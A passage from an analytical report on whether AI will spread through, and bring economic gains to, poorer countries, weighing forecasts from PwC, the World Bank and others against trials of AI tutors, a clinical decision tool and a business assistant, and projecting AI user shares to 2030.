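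This evidence is suggestive, but Japan and South Korea are rich countries with excellent internet access. Microsoft also notes that new government policies took effect in Japan during the same period. A similar improvement in how well AI handles the local language would do less for a country where only a third of people are online. The international version of the test covers 14 languages, but only two of them, Swahili and Yoruba, are from sub-Saharan Africa, so a rising average score is weak evidence that AI is improving in most African languages.

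Another 2025 paper from Misra's laboratory, *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, tried to separate the effect of language from the effects of income and access. It estimated that in countries whose main languages have little digital text, the share of AI users was about 20 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, for example 8 per cent instead of 10. The South's share is 44 per cent below the North's, so language can explain only part of the difference, even in those countries. Countries with little digital text also differ from others in ways that a statistical model may miss, such as how much office work they have.

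AI can also cost more to use in some languages than in others. AI companies charge software developers by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Newer systems split many languages more efficiently, which has reduced the extra cost but not removed it.

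Ordinary users can get a free ChatGPT account, but it has tighter limits than a paid one. A standard subscription costs 20 dollars a month in the United States. That comes to 240 dollars a year, more than a fifth of average annual income in any country the World Bank classes as low-income. In August 2025 OpenAI began selling a cheaper plan in India for 399 rupees a month, about a fifth of the price of its standard plan there, and from November it gave new subscribers a year free. Some of the recent growth in AI use in poorer countries may therefore depend on discounts that companies could withdraw.

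## Is AI producing the gains forecast for poorer countries?

AI has helped some pupils, farmers and shopkeepers in poorer countries, but nobody has shown that it has made a whole country richer, healthier or better educated. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) is optimistic about AI overall but says such evidence is hard to find. Most forecasts of national gains will be impossible to score for accuracy, and the best trials measure much smaller things than the forecasts describe.

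### The main forecasts

The best-known forecasts come from the consultancy PwC, the African Development Bank, the World Bank and *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Some of the World Bank's forecasts are in its August report, and others are in *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), an analysis by Ayhan Kose and Kersten Stamm.

| Maker and date | Forecast | Could anyone score it? |
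|---|---|---|
| PwC, 2017 | AI would raise GDP in 2030 by 26 per cent in China and by 5.6 per cent in a group made up of Africa, Oceania and the smaller Asian markets | No. It compares 2030 with an imaginary 2030 without AI |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Perhaps 20 per cent growth a year in developing countries, which would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's income in 5 to 10 years | Partly. Growth is easy to measure, but the period starts only when "powerful AI" arrives |
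| African Development Bank, December 2025 | Up to 1 trillion dollars of extra GDP in Africa by 2035 | No, for the same reason as PwC's |
| World Bank, June 2026 | Productivity would grow 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points a year faster from 2026 to 2039 | Partly. Productivity is measurable, but AI's share of any change is not |
| World Bank, August 2026 | At best, developing countries' potential growth would average 4.9 per cent a year in the 2020s instead of 4.1 | Partly, with the same difficulty |
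| World Bank, August 2026 | AI could do in a decade what might otherwise take a century | No. It doesn't specify what would be done |

When the World Bank (2026) launched the report, it also made the last claim conditional on governments acting quickly to improve electricity, internet access, skills and institutions. If the gains don't appear, the Bank can say that governments were too slow.

Amodei called growth of 20 per cent a year a dream scenario that people would have to work for, so it is closer to a target than a forecast. An economy growing at that rate would be 2.5 times as large after five years and 6.2 times as large after ten. Average income in China is about five times that of sub-Saharan Africa after adjusting for prices, and Africa's population is growing by about 2.5 per cent a year, so catching up with today's China at that rate would take about ten years. China grew by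 about 10 per cent a year in its three fastest decades.

The growth estimates differ so much mainly because their makers disagree about two numbers:

extra output ≈ share of work that AI helps with × gain in productivity on that work

Kose and Stamm report that estimates of the share of work affected by AI in the United States range from 5 to 15 per cent. Gains on single tasks range from 15 per cent, among customer-support agents in the Philippines, to 50 per cent or more. Multiplying the low figures (0.05 × 0.15) gives a gain of about 0.75 per cent of output. Over a decade that is 0.07 percentage points a year, the economist Daron Acemoglu's cautious estimate. The high figures give about ten times as much, close to the optimists' estimate of 1 point a year. In poorer countries the share of work affected is probably smaller, because fewer people do the kind of work that AI can help with.

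The June scenarios assume the same productivity gain for every country despite that difference. Kose and Stamm call them upper bounds, and especially optimistic for poorer countries. The August scenario is more realistic on this point and shows poorer countries catching up more slowly. AI would raise potential growth, the rate an economy can sustain without rising inflation, from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent in advanced economies. Developing countries would then grow 1.3 percentage points faster than advanced economies, instead of 2.9.

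The August figures also look too high. If they are averages for the whole decade, and the gains begin in 2026, developing countries would need about 2 extra percentage points of growth a year from 2026 to 2029. Rich countries would need 6 extra points, and so would have to grow by about 7 per cent a year, faster than China has recently.

### AI tutors in Ghana and Nigeria

Rori is a maths tutor that pupils message on WhatsApp. Owen Henkel and colleagues tested it with about 1,000 pupils in 11 Ghanaian schools run by Rising Academies, the school network that developed it. The treatment group used Rori on a phone for an hour a week for eight months, on top of their ordinary lessons. Their scores improved by about 0.36 standard deviations more than other pupils'. The World Bank estimates that this equals nearly a year of maths learning, for as little as 5 dollars a pupil.

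It is less clear whether Rori would work as well in ordinary schools. Asiedu, Henkel and Horne-Robinson (2024) explain in *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in poor resource settings* that staff often visited the schools in the first study to make sure that pupils used Rori as planned. The researchers therefore registered a pilot in 17 schools, including five government schools, to test Rori without that supervision. But by their own calculation, the pilot could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.49 standard deviations or more, which is larger than the effect in the first study. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, is supporting a trial with 45 schools and about 8,100 pupils that should settle the question, described in its *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts*.

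The Nigerian trial used an ordinary chatbot, Microsoft's Copilot, then running on GPT-4. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, 2025) invited first-year senior secondary pupils at nine schools in Benin City to after-school English sessions and chose participants at random from those who were interested. Pupils worked in pairs at a computer for up to twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. A teacher kept them on task and gave them opening prompts that told the chatbot to act as a tutor rather than simply give answers.

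Pupils who won a place scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who did not, and 0.21 higher in the school's own end-of-year English exam, which covered much more than the sessions did. Both tutors led to far larger gains than the laptops in Peru, which came without organised lessons.

There are three reasons to be cautious about the Nigerian result. The other pupils got no extra sessions, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from that of up to 18 more hours of supervised English. Only 64 per cent of the winners and 50 per cent of the losers took the final test, though De Simone and colleagues adjusted for this in two ways and still found a gain. Finally, one school supplied a third of the pupils, and without it the gain on the whole test fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

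De Simone and colleagues also estimated the gain from a full school year. They found that pupils gained about 0.031 standard deviations for each day attended, and multiplied this by 72 days to get 2.2 standard deviations. That would put an average pupil ahead of almost 99 per cent of the others. They assumed that the seventieth session helps as much as the tenth, which a six-week trial cannot test.

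### The clinical assistant in Nairobi

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Its AI Consult tool reads the officer's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, Korom and colleagues (2025) found that officers with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors.

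A more demanding test came in June 2026 with Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and followed 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others.

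The raw percentages are slightly misleading because the two groups of patients came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23 per cent of the patients in the AI group and 9 per cent of those in the other group. After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. That could mean anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospital admissions and deaths would require more than 100,000 patients.

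The tool did improve the officers' written work. Experts who reviewed 2,000 records rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans higher when officers had AI. Running the model cost about 4 US cents a patient, while antibiotic spending fell by about 15 cents.

The experts also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had given its most serious warning. They judged about 92 per cent of its advice to be safe and appropriate, but the officers followed it fully in only 20 per cent of the cases and not at all in 23 per cent. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, so its care was probably already better than average, and the tool might achieve more in clinics with poorer care.

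AI advice may improve patient records without improving care. Jason Abaluck and colleagues tested it at two Nigerian clinics, where health workers wrote a treatment plan and could revise it after reading the AI's comments. Doctors who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but doctors who examined the same patients in person saw little or no improvement. Reviewers identified the errors behind Korom's error rates from records, which is a reason to give those rates less weight than the later trial.

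The World Bank finds that only 0.2 per cent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Even the better studies often measure an intermediate step. In Bangladesh, AI that reads images of the eye helped clinics screen nearly 40 per cent more patients a day for a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The extra screening prevents blindness only if patients who have the complication can then get treatment.

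### Farmers and shopkeepers

The farming example the World Bank cites most prominently comes from the Indian state of Telangana and involves weather forecasts rather than chatbots. Fiona Burlig and colleagues randomly chose which of 250 villages would receive a long-range forecast of the monsoon's arrival. Farmers planted less land if they learned the rains would come later than they had expected, and spent more on their crops if the news was better than expected.

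According to the World Bank, some farmers increased their spending by up to a third and others had net savings of up to 560 dollars. These are the largest effects in particular groups, so they overstate what the forecast was worth to a typical farmer.

Chatbots have had less success with business advice. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues followed 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs for five months after giving a random group of them an assistant that ran on GPT-4. The assistant had no clear effect on average revenue or profit. Entrepreneurs who had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10 per cent worse with it, and those who had been doing well may have done more than 15 per cent better. Otis and colleagues found that both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but differed in which advice they chose to follow.

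This fits poorly with the World Bank's main argument that AI can supply expertise that poor countries lack. A shopkeeper who gets ten suggestions still has to know which one suits the shop. A price cut, for example, may attract enough new customers to pay for itself at one stall but wipe out the profit at another. In Nigeria, too, pupils with better earlier marks and richer families gained more from the chatbot, and in China the firms that gained most from AI were already highly productive.

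Other studies have found the opposite. Kose and Stamm note that in some occupations AI helps the least experienced workers most. The task may explain the difference. A customer-support agent needs the right answer to a specific question, which AI can often provide, while a business owner has to decide which problem to work on.

### From a good trial to a national gain

Trials usually take place where conditions are good. The Nigerian researchers chose schools that had computer labs, and even there power cuts and internet failures interrupted sessions. Across sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools have no reliable electricity and more than two-thirds have no dependable internet. Penda's clinics already kept electronic records, which the tool requires.

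A programme may also do worse when a government runs it. When Tessa Bold and colleagues tested extra teachers on short contracts in Kenya, test scores rose where a charity managed the teachers but did not change where the government did. The same could easily happen to an AI tutor that needs someone to charge the phones and keep pupils on task.

AI also needs more upkeep than a textbook. Companies change the models behind their chatbots, so a ministry may be using something quite different from what researchers tested. Agweyu and colleagues therefore describe their result as a benchmark for its time. Newer models may well do better, but they need to be tested, and few governments in poorer countries evaluate the AI they use.

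Fitting AI to local practice is harder than providing a phone signal. The World Bank describes a medical tool in Nigeria that recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had been trained on data from patients in rich countries. A test that costs little for a well-insured patient in Los Angeles may use up money that a family in Lagos needs for medicine. Adapting the tool would require good Nigerian medical records, which may not exist.

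Trial results can also overstate the gain to a country, because a shop may grow by taking customers from its neighbours, as critics of the M-Pesa study pointed out. This matters little for tutoring, because one pupil's better English does not make another's worse.

The trials are still useful. If the large Rori trial finds gains in government schools, that will be much stronger evidence than anything available now, because most Ghanaian children attend those schools.

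### The dispute over jobs

Optimists point out that AI threatens a smaller share of jobs in poorer countries. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and make people more productive in another 16.2 per cent. In high-income countries, the figures are 14.2 and 18.7 per cent. AI could therefore help about 3.6 workers for each one it might replace in poorer countries, but only 1.3 in rich ones.

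The exact percentages are not very reliable. In the foreword to the same report, the World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, puts the share at risk at less than a tenth in developing countries and more than a third in high-income ones. An International Monetary Fund estimate that also counts jobs AI would help puts the exposed share at 60 per cent in advanced economies and 26 per cent in low-income countries. In all three comparisons, poorer countries are less exposed, mainly because more of their people farm, trade or do manual work. This also limits what they can gain from AI.

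Pessimists worry about AI's effect on a small group of unusually good jobs. Call centres and other outsourced office work employ about 1.8 million people in the Philippines, roughly 4 per cent of the workforce, and earn about 8 per cent of GDP. The World Bank reports that on one large online freelance platform, jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 per cent in 2025, with the largest falls in occupations that AI can easily replace. In India, monthly job advertisements fell for the white-collar work most exposed to AI, and in both India and China new entrants to the job market suffered most.

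Some studies, however, suggest that AI could increase outsourcing by making overseas workers more productive, and others find no effect. The World Bank also finds that employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI. This is weak evidence, because finance and software were already growing and might have grown faster without AI. A fall in work on one freelance platform is also weak evidence, because clients may have moved to another platform or hired people directly.

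The warning of "premature automation" concerns jobs that do not exist yet. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2021 that labour-saving technology could take away poorer countries' advantage in cheap labour. China and South Korea grew rich partly by making goods for export with low-paid workers, and India and the Philippines have sold office services in a similar way. If software can answer calls and robots can sew shirts, a country that starts later may lose both routes before it grows rich. The economist Dani Rodrik had already found a similar pattern in manufacturing, where newer industrialisers reached their peak share of factory jobs earlier and at lower incomes than older ones did.

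Low exposure today does not rebut this warning, since it may only mean that a country has not yet developed industries such as call centres. Gill, one of the optimists, also accepts that AI could close off a promising route to middle-class work. The evidence is strongest for routine office services and much weaker for factories, where the World Bank describes only what smarter robots might do.

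## What do the past cases predict for the spread of AI?

AI will probably spread through poorer countries much as the mobile internet did, but its benefits will depend on the same things that held back e-government and school laptops. About 30 per cent of working-age people in the Global South will probably use AI by the end of 2030, up from 16 per cent in mid-2026. There is only about a 15 per cent chance that, by 2035, AI will clearly have delivered the national gains its promoters forecast.

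### Why AI resembles the mobile phone

People can open a chatbot on a phone they already own, and free versions let people without a steady income use AI, much as prepaid credit let them make calls. Bhatia, Antoni and Ciesinski (2025) make the optimistic case in *Note on the Four Lenses of AI Adoption in Developing Economies*. They describe AI in the Global South as spreading from the bottom up, mainly through phones, with entrepreneurs finding ways around weak infrastructure.

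The early spread of generative AI was fast. Fink and colleagues report that the United States' share of generative AI traffic fell from more than 70 per cent at launch to about 25 per cent a month later.

Competition also helps AI spread, as it did with phones. Some companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and adapt, and the best of these are only months behind the strongest closed models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that use of the model from the Chinese company DeepSeek is two to four times as high in Africa as elsewhere. However, the largest open models need expensive servers, so most firms in poor countries would have to rent computing power to run one.

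Latecomers sometimes catch up quickly because they get a cheaper and better product that others have already tried. *Investigating international new product diffusion speed* (2012) cites earlier studies in which developing countries often adopted products faster than rich countries had at the same stage, and finds that India and Brazil adopted home computers fairly quickly. The paper covers 31 countries that produce about 80 per cent of the world's output, so it is weak evidence about the poorest countries.

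The mobile internet is a better comparison for AI than the mobile phone. A basic phone works without a data plan, and people who cannot read can use it. Chatbots usually need a smartphone and an internet connection, which most Africans do not have.

### Why the gains look more like those of e-government

A new phone is useful to a trader from the first call, but a clinic, ministry or factory usually has to change how it works before AI is much use. A World Bank report groups what countries need for AI under connectivity, computing power, context (local data and applications) and competency (digital skills).

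Sub-Saharan Africa is short of all four. The World Bank reports that the region has 18 per cent of the world's people but 0.6 per cent of its data-centre capacity, and that about 900 million people there are offline. For now, the shortage of data centres matters much less than the number of people offline, since Africans can use computers abroad, just as they use phones made abroad.

Firms in poorer countries use AI less as well. About 23 per cent of formal firms in India use some form of AI, compared with 43 per cent in the United States, and the gap is wider for advanced uses. These figures depend heavily on how AI use is defined. The earlier World Bank report estimated "intentional" adoption at only 8 per cent of firms even in advanced economies.

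AI use also depends on the kind of work people do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reported use in the United States ranges from 18 per cent in the information sector to 1.4 per cent in construction and agriculture. More than half of workers in low-income countries are farmers, so AI use at work would be lower there than in the United States even if every industry matched the American rate.

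For firms, the closest comparison to AI is other business software. Cirera, Comin, Cruz and Lee used it in a background paper for the World Bank's 2026 report, drawing lessons for AI from other advanced digital technologies. In a survey that Cirera, Comin and Cruz published in 2022, most firms upgraded their technology gradually.

The mobile internet is the best guide to how many people will use AI, but e-government, school laptops and business software are better guides to whether using it will bring benefits.

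### What is different about AI

AI can supply expertise, one of the scarce things that earlier technologies needed to be useful. Laptops in Peru needed teachers who knew how to use them in class, whereas a chatbot can explain fractions itself. How much this matters depends on how well the AI suits the place where it is used.

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology "inappropriate" when it suits conditions in leading countries but not those of the firms that adopt it later. The Nigerian medical tool that recommended too many laboratory tests is one example, and a mismatch in language is another. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) cites a finding that countries whose languages are common in AI training data have adopted AI at about twice the rate of others. Much of that difference reflects income and internet access, and the effect of language alone seems to be closer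 to 20 per cent.

A simple model that Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps published in 1966, and on which Acemoglu and colleagues build, shows what is at stake. Suppose the best technology in the world improves at a rate g, and each year a poorer country closes a fraction σ of its gap with the best. In the long run, its technology settles at this share of the best:

σ / (σ + g)

If progress at the frontier (g) and learning in the poorer country (σ) both run at 2 per cent a year, the country ends up at half the level of the leaders. If AI raises g to 3 per cent but leaves σ unchanged, the country falls to 40 per cent of the leaders' level, although it eventually grows faster than before. If AI also raises σ to 3 per cent, the country stays at half, and if σ doubles to 4 per cent, it reaches 57 per cent. AI therefore narrows the gap only if it raises σ by a larger proportion than g.

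Nobody has directly measured whether AI raises σ. The tutoring trials in Ghana and Nigeria suggest that it can, but the trial with Kenyan entrepreneurs suggests that people need some expertise to pick out good advice. AI is still improving quickly, whereas a phone call in 2008 was much the same as one in 1998. If AI can soon run a firm's accounts or a clinic's records with little supervision, it will need fewer complements, and the past cases will be a worse guide.

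Foreign control is the other big difference. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations: Emerging Opportunities for Developing Countries* (2025) reports that high-income countries, with 17 per cent of the world's people, account for 87 per cent of notable AI models and 91 per cent of venture capital funding. *AI Diffusion to Low-Middle Income Countries* (Andersson Lipcsey, 2024) found that the 16 lower-middle-income countries it studied depended on the United States mainly for research and links between firms, and would increasingly depend on China through trade.

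Africans also depended on foreign companies for their phones, but a handset keeps working after its maker stops supporting it. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can raise the price, change the model or withdraw the service. Open models reduce that risk, but they do less to change where the profits go. The World Bank notes that no established global institution redistributes income between countries on a large scale, as governments do within them.

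### What the long-run trends predict for AI

Historical trends give wildly different forecasts for AI, depending on which technologies go into them. Fink and colleagues estimated how adoption lags and intensity of use change with a technology's year of invention. Their equation for lags has the form

ln(lag) = ρ + ω × (year of invention − 1820)

For developing economies over the whole two centuries, ρ is 4.538 and ω is −0.0122. If we date the invention of generative AI to 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, the right-hand side is 4.538 − 0.0122 × 202, or 2.07, which means a lag of about 8 years. The table gives the same calculation for the other equations.

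| Technologies used | Lag, developing economies | Lag, advanced economies | Intensity of use in developing economies, as a share of the advanced level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.0 years | 10.0 years | 51% |
| Invented before 1990 | 11.9 years | 11.6 years | 29% |
| Invented after 1990 | 1.7 years | 1.0 year | 151% |

The first row implies that poorer countries would get AI two years before rich ones, which is absurd. The spread predicted in the first two rows is also far too slow, because generative AI reached almost every economy within 16 months of ChatGPT's release.

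The estimated lag in the last row is about right, but partly by luck. It extrapolates the trend from 2G, 3G and 4G networks to 13 years after the newest of them. The standard error on the slope for advanced economies is so large that the one-year estimate could easily be anything from a few months to four or five years. The 151 per cent comes from data on network coverage, not use.

Of the three estimates of intensity, 51 per cent looks the most reasonable because it is close to a figure for AI itself: in mid-2026, the Global South's AI user share was 56 per cent of the North's. This is weak evidence, though, because intensity measures how much people use a technology, while user share measures how many people use it.

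### How internet access limits AI use

A forecast for a particular region can start from a simple identity:

AI user share = share of people online × share of those online who use AI

In the ITU's Africa region, 36 per cent of people are online. If 23 per cent of those online used AI, as across the Global South in early 2026, the region's AI user share would be about 8 per cent. That is close to the 8.7 per cent that Misra and colleagues estimated for a group of African countries in 2025. If half of those online used AI, the share would be 18 per cent. To match the Global North's 28.8 per cent, 80 per cent of those online would have to use it.

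Internet use in Africa has grown by roughly 2 percentage points a year since about 2010, so it may reach 46 per cent by the end of 2030. If 35 per cent of those online then use AI, 16 per cent of the population will be AI users, twice today's share but still far below the current share in the North. Plausible estimates range from about 8 per cent, if the newly connected show little interest in AI, to 28 per cent, if 52 per cent of people are online and more than half of them use it.

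The true AI user share could be a few points higher, because the internet figures include young children.

### How many people will use AI by 2030?

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a ceiling. The standard version is the logistic curve, in which K is the ceiling, t is time, and a and b set the curve's position and speed:

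share = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

*Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017) explains that forecasters need data from beyond the steepest point of a technology's growth curve to work out how fast it is spreading. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) adds that by the time there are enough data for a reliable curve, most of the growth has already happened.

Microsoft's estimates of the share of people in the Global South who use AI rose from 13.1 to 16.2 per cent in about a year. Each curve below passes exactly through both estimates.

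| Assumed ceiling | Share at end of 2027 | Share at end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 24% |
| 40% | 21% | 30% |
| 60% | 22% | 34% |
| 90% | 22% | 37% |
| No ceiling, steady growth of 24% a year | 22% | 42% |

A ceiling of 25 per cent looks too low, since Microsoft put the share in Norway, Ireland and France at nearly 50 per cent in early 2026, but the southern data don't rule it out.

The middle curve predicts that 34 per cent of people in the South will use AI at the end of 2030. A forecast of 30 per cent is more reasonable, because nine of the twelve leapfrogging forecasts in the scorecard were too high. If three-quarters of people in the South are online by then, a 30 per cent share would require 40 per cent of those online to use AI, compared with about 31 per cent of people online in the North in early 2026. There is perhaps an 80 per cent chance that the true figure will be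 between 20 and 45 per cent. This range is wider than the spread of the curves because Microsoft may change its method and the record covers only one year. Early forecasts for mobile phones and mobile money were also based on little data. Safaricom's 1999 forecast was too low by a factor of about twenty, and the 2009 mobile money forecasts were too high by a factor of about four.

In *Worldwide GenAI Adoption Forecast 2026*, published by the market research firm eMarketer, Elliott and Rawlings expect 2.39 billion people to use generative AI each month in 2026, including 545.6 million in China and 406.5 million in India. They expect 3.28 billion monthly users in 2030.

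These numbers are far higher than Microsoft's, which imply about 1 billion users in mid-2026. Microsoft's mid-2025 share for India implies roughly 140 million users, about a third of eMarketer's figure for the following year. China's official survey had already counted 515 million users by June 2025, so eMarketer's figure for China implies little growth. As with solar kits, how users are counted could affect the score more than anything that happens before 2030.

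eMarketer's 2030 forecast has perhaps a 75 per cent chance of passing the arrival test, if usage is measured by eMarketer's own count. That is well above the scorecard's 43 per cent, because usage would have to grow by only about 5 per cent a year to reach nine-tenths of the forecast. eMarketer also sells research, so it has less reason than an AI company to exaggerate.

### Skipping, use and benefit

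AI might let countries skip the slow training of professionals such as doctors, teachers and accountants. A clear pass would mean that by 2035 poorer countries routinely provide some such service through AI without first building up the profession as rich countries did. The scorecard's rate for a clear pass on skipping is 20 per cent. AI's ability to supply expertise is a reason to raise that figure, but AI needs electricity, the internet and usually some schooling, and the best medical evidence so far comes from a tool that helps trained staff, so about 10 per cent seems right. The chance of a partial pass, in which AI replaces some professional help and staff provide the rest, is around 60 per cent, the same as the scorecard's rate.

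The gap between North and South in the share of people who use AI will probably close slowly. If the North follows similar curves with ceilings of 50 to 90 per cent, between 46 and 60 per cent of its working-age people will use AI by the end of 2030. With the South at 30 per cent, its share would be between half and two-thirds of the North's, close to today's 56 per cent.

The gap in how much people use AI is likely to be wider. In low-income countries 32 per cent of people are online, compared with 93 per cent in high-income ones. Even if everyone online used AI the same amount, use per person in low-income countries would be about a third of that in high-income ones. In the World Bank's historical data, about 10 per cent of recent technologies that gained a foothold in a developing country reached half the level of use in the leading countries. For AI in low-income countries, a better estimate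 of the chance of reaching that level by 2035 is 5 per cent.

Heavy use is also growing fast, though user figures mostly don't capture it. Microsoft reports that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little help, were involved in 83,000 accepted software changes on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026.

AI has already earned a partial pass on benefit, because the tutoring trials found measurable gains. A clear pass would require something like the World Bank's lowest June scenario, in which productivity in developing countries grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster by 2035, and the industries that use AI most would have to account for the improvement. On the scorecard, 10 per cent of past cases produced clear benefits. AI's potential to supply expertise raises the estimate to about 15 per cent, but the Nairobi and Kenyan business trials are reasons not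 to go much higher.

What people ask AI for gives some grounds for hope. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* analysed 686,722 conversations by 54,841 people and found that schooling was the most prominent use and made up a larger share in poorer countries. Pupils in Peru, by contrast, used their laptops mostly for other things. But some pupils are surely getting AI to do their homework.

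### What should change these forecasts

The curves for the number of users will be hard to tell apart for some time. At the end of 2027 they differ by only about two percentage points, probably less than the error in Microsoft's estimates, so only a figure well outside that range should change the forecast much.

Missing data will make other forecasts hard to score. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) began with 141 countries but had complete data for only 114 on Claude, 106 on Microsoft's measure and 88 on ChatGPT. Poor countries are probably missing more often than rich ones, so a rising average may leave out the places where AI is spreading most slowly.

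In the table, the ranges for the probabilities are rough judgements, guided by the scorecard's intervals.

| Forecast | Estimate | Range | Would raise it | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: AI user share in the Global South, end of 2030 | 30% | 20–45% | A share above 24% at the end of 2027 | A share below 19% at the end of 2027 |
| Arrival: AI user share in the ITU's Africa region, end of 2030 | 16% | 8–28% | Internet use growing by 3 points a year or more | Newly connected people rarely trying AI |
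| Skipping: chance of a clear pass by 2035 | 10% | 3–30% | Patients doing as well with AI alone as with a clinician for common illnesses | Tools that work only with trained staff |
| Use: the South's AI user share relative to the North's, end of 2030 | 58% | 45–75% | The South growing clearly faster in proportional terms for a full year | Companies ending free or discounted plans |
| Use: chance that low-income countries reach half the rich-country amount per person by 2035 | 5% | 1–15% | Much cheaper smartphones and data | Paid agents accounting for most AI use |
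| Benefit: chance of a clear pass by 2035 | 15% | 5–35% | Gains in Ghana's government schools in the large Rori trial, then in national test scores | No gain in that trial, or large job losses in outsourced office work |
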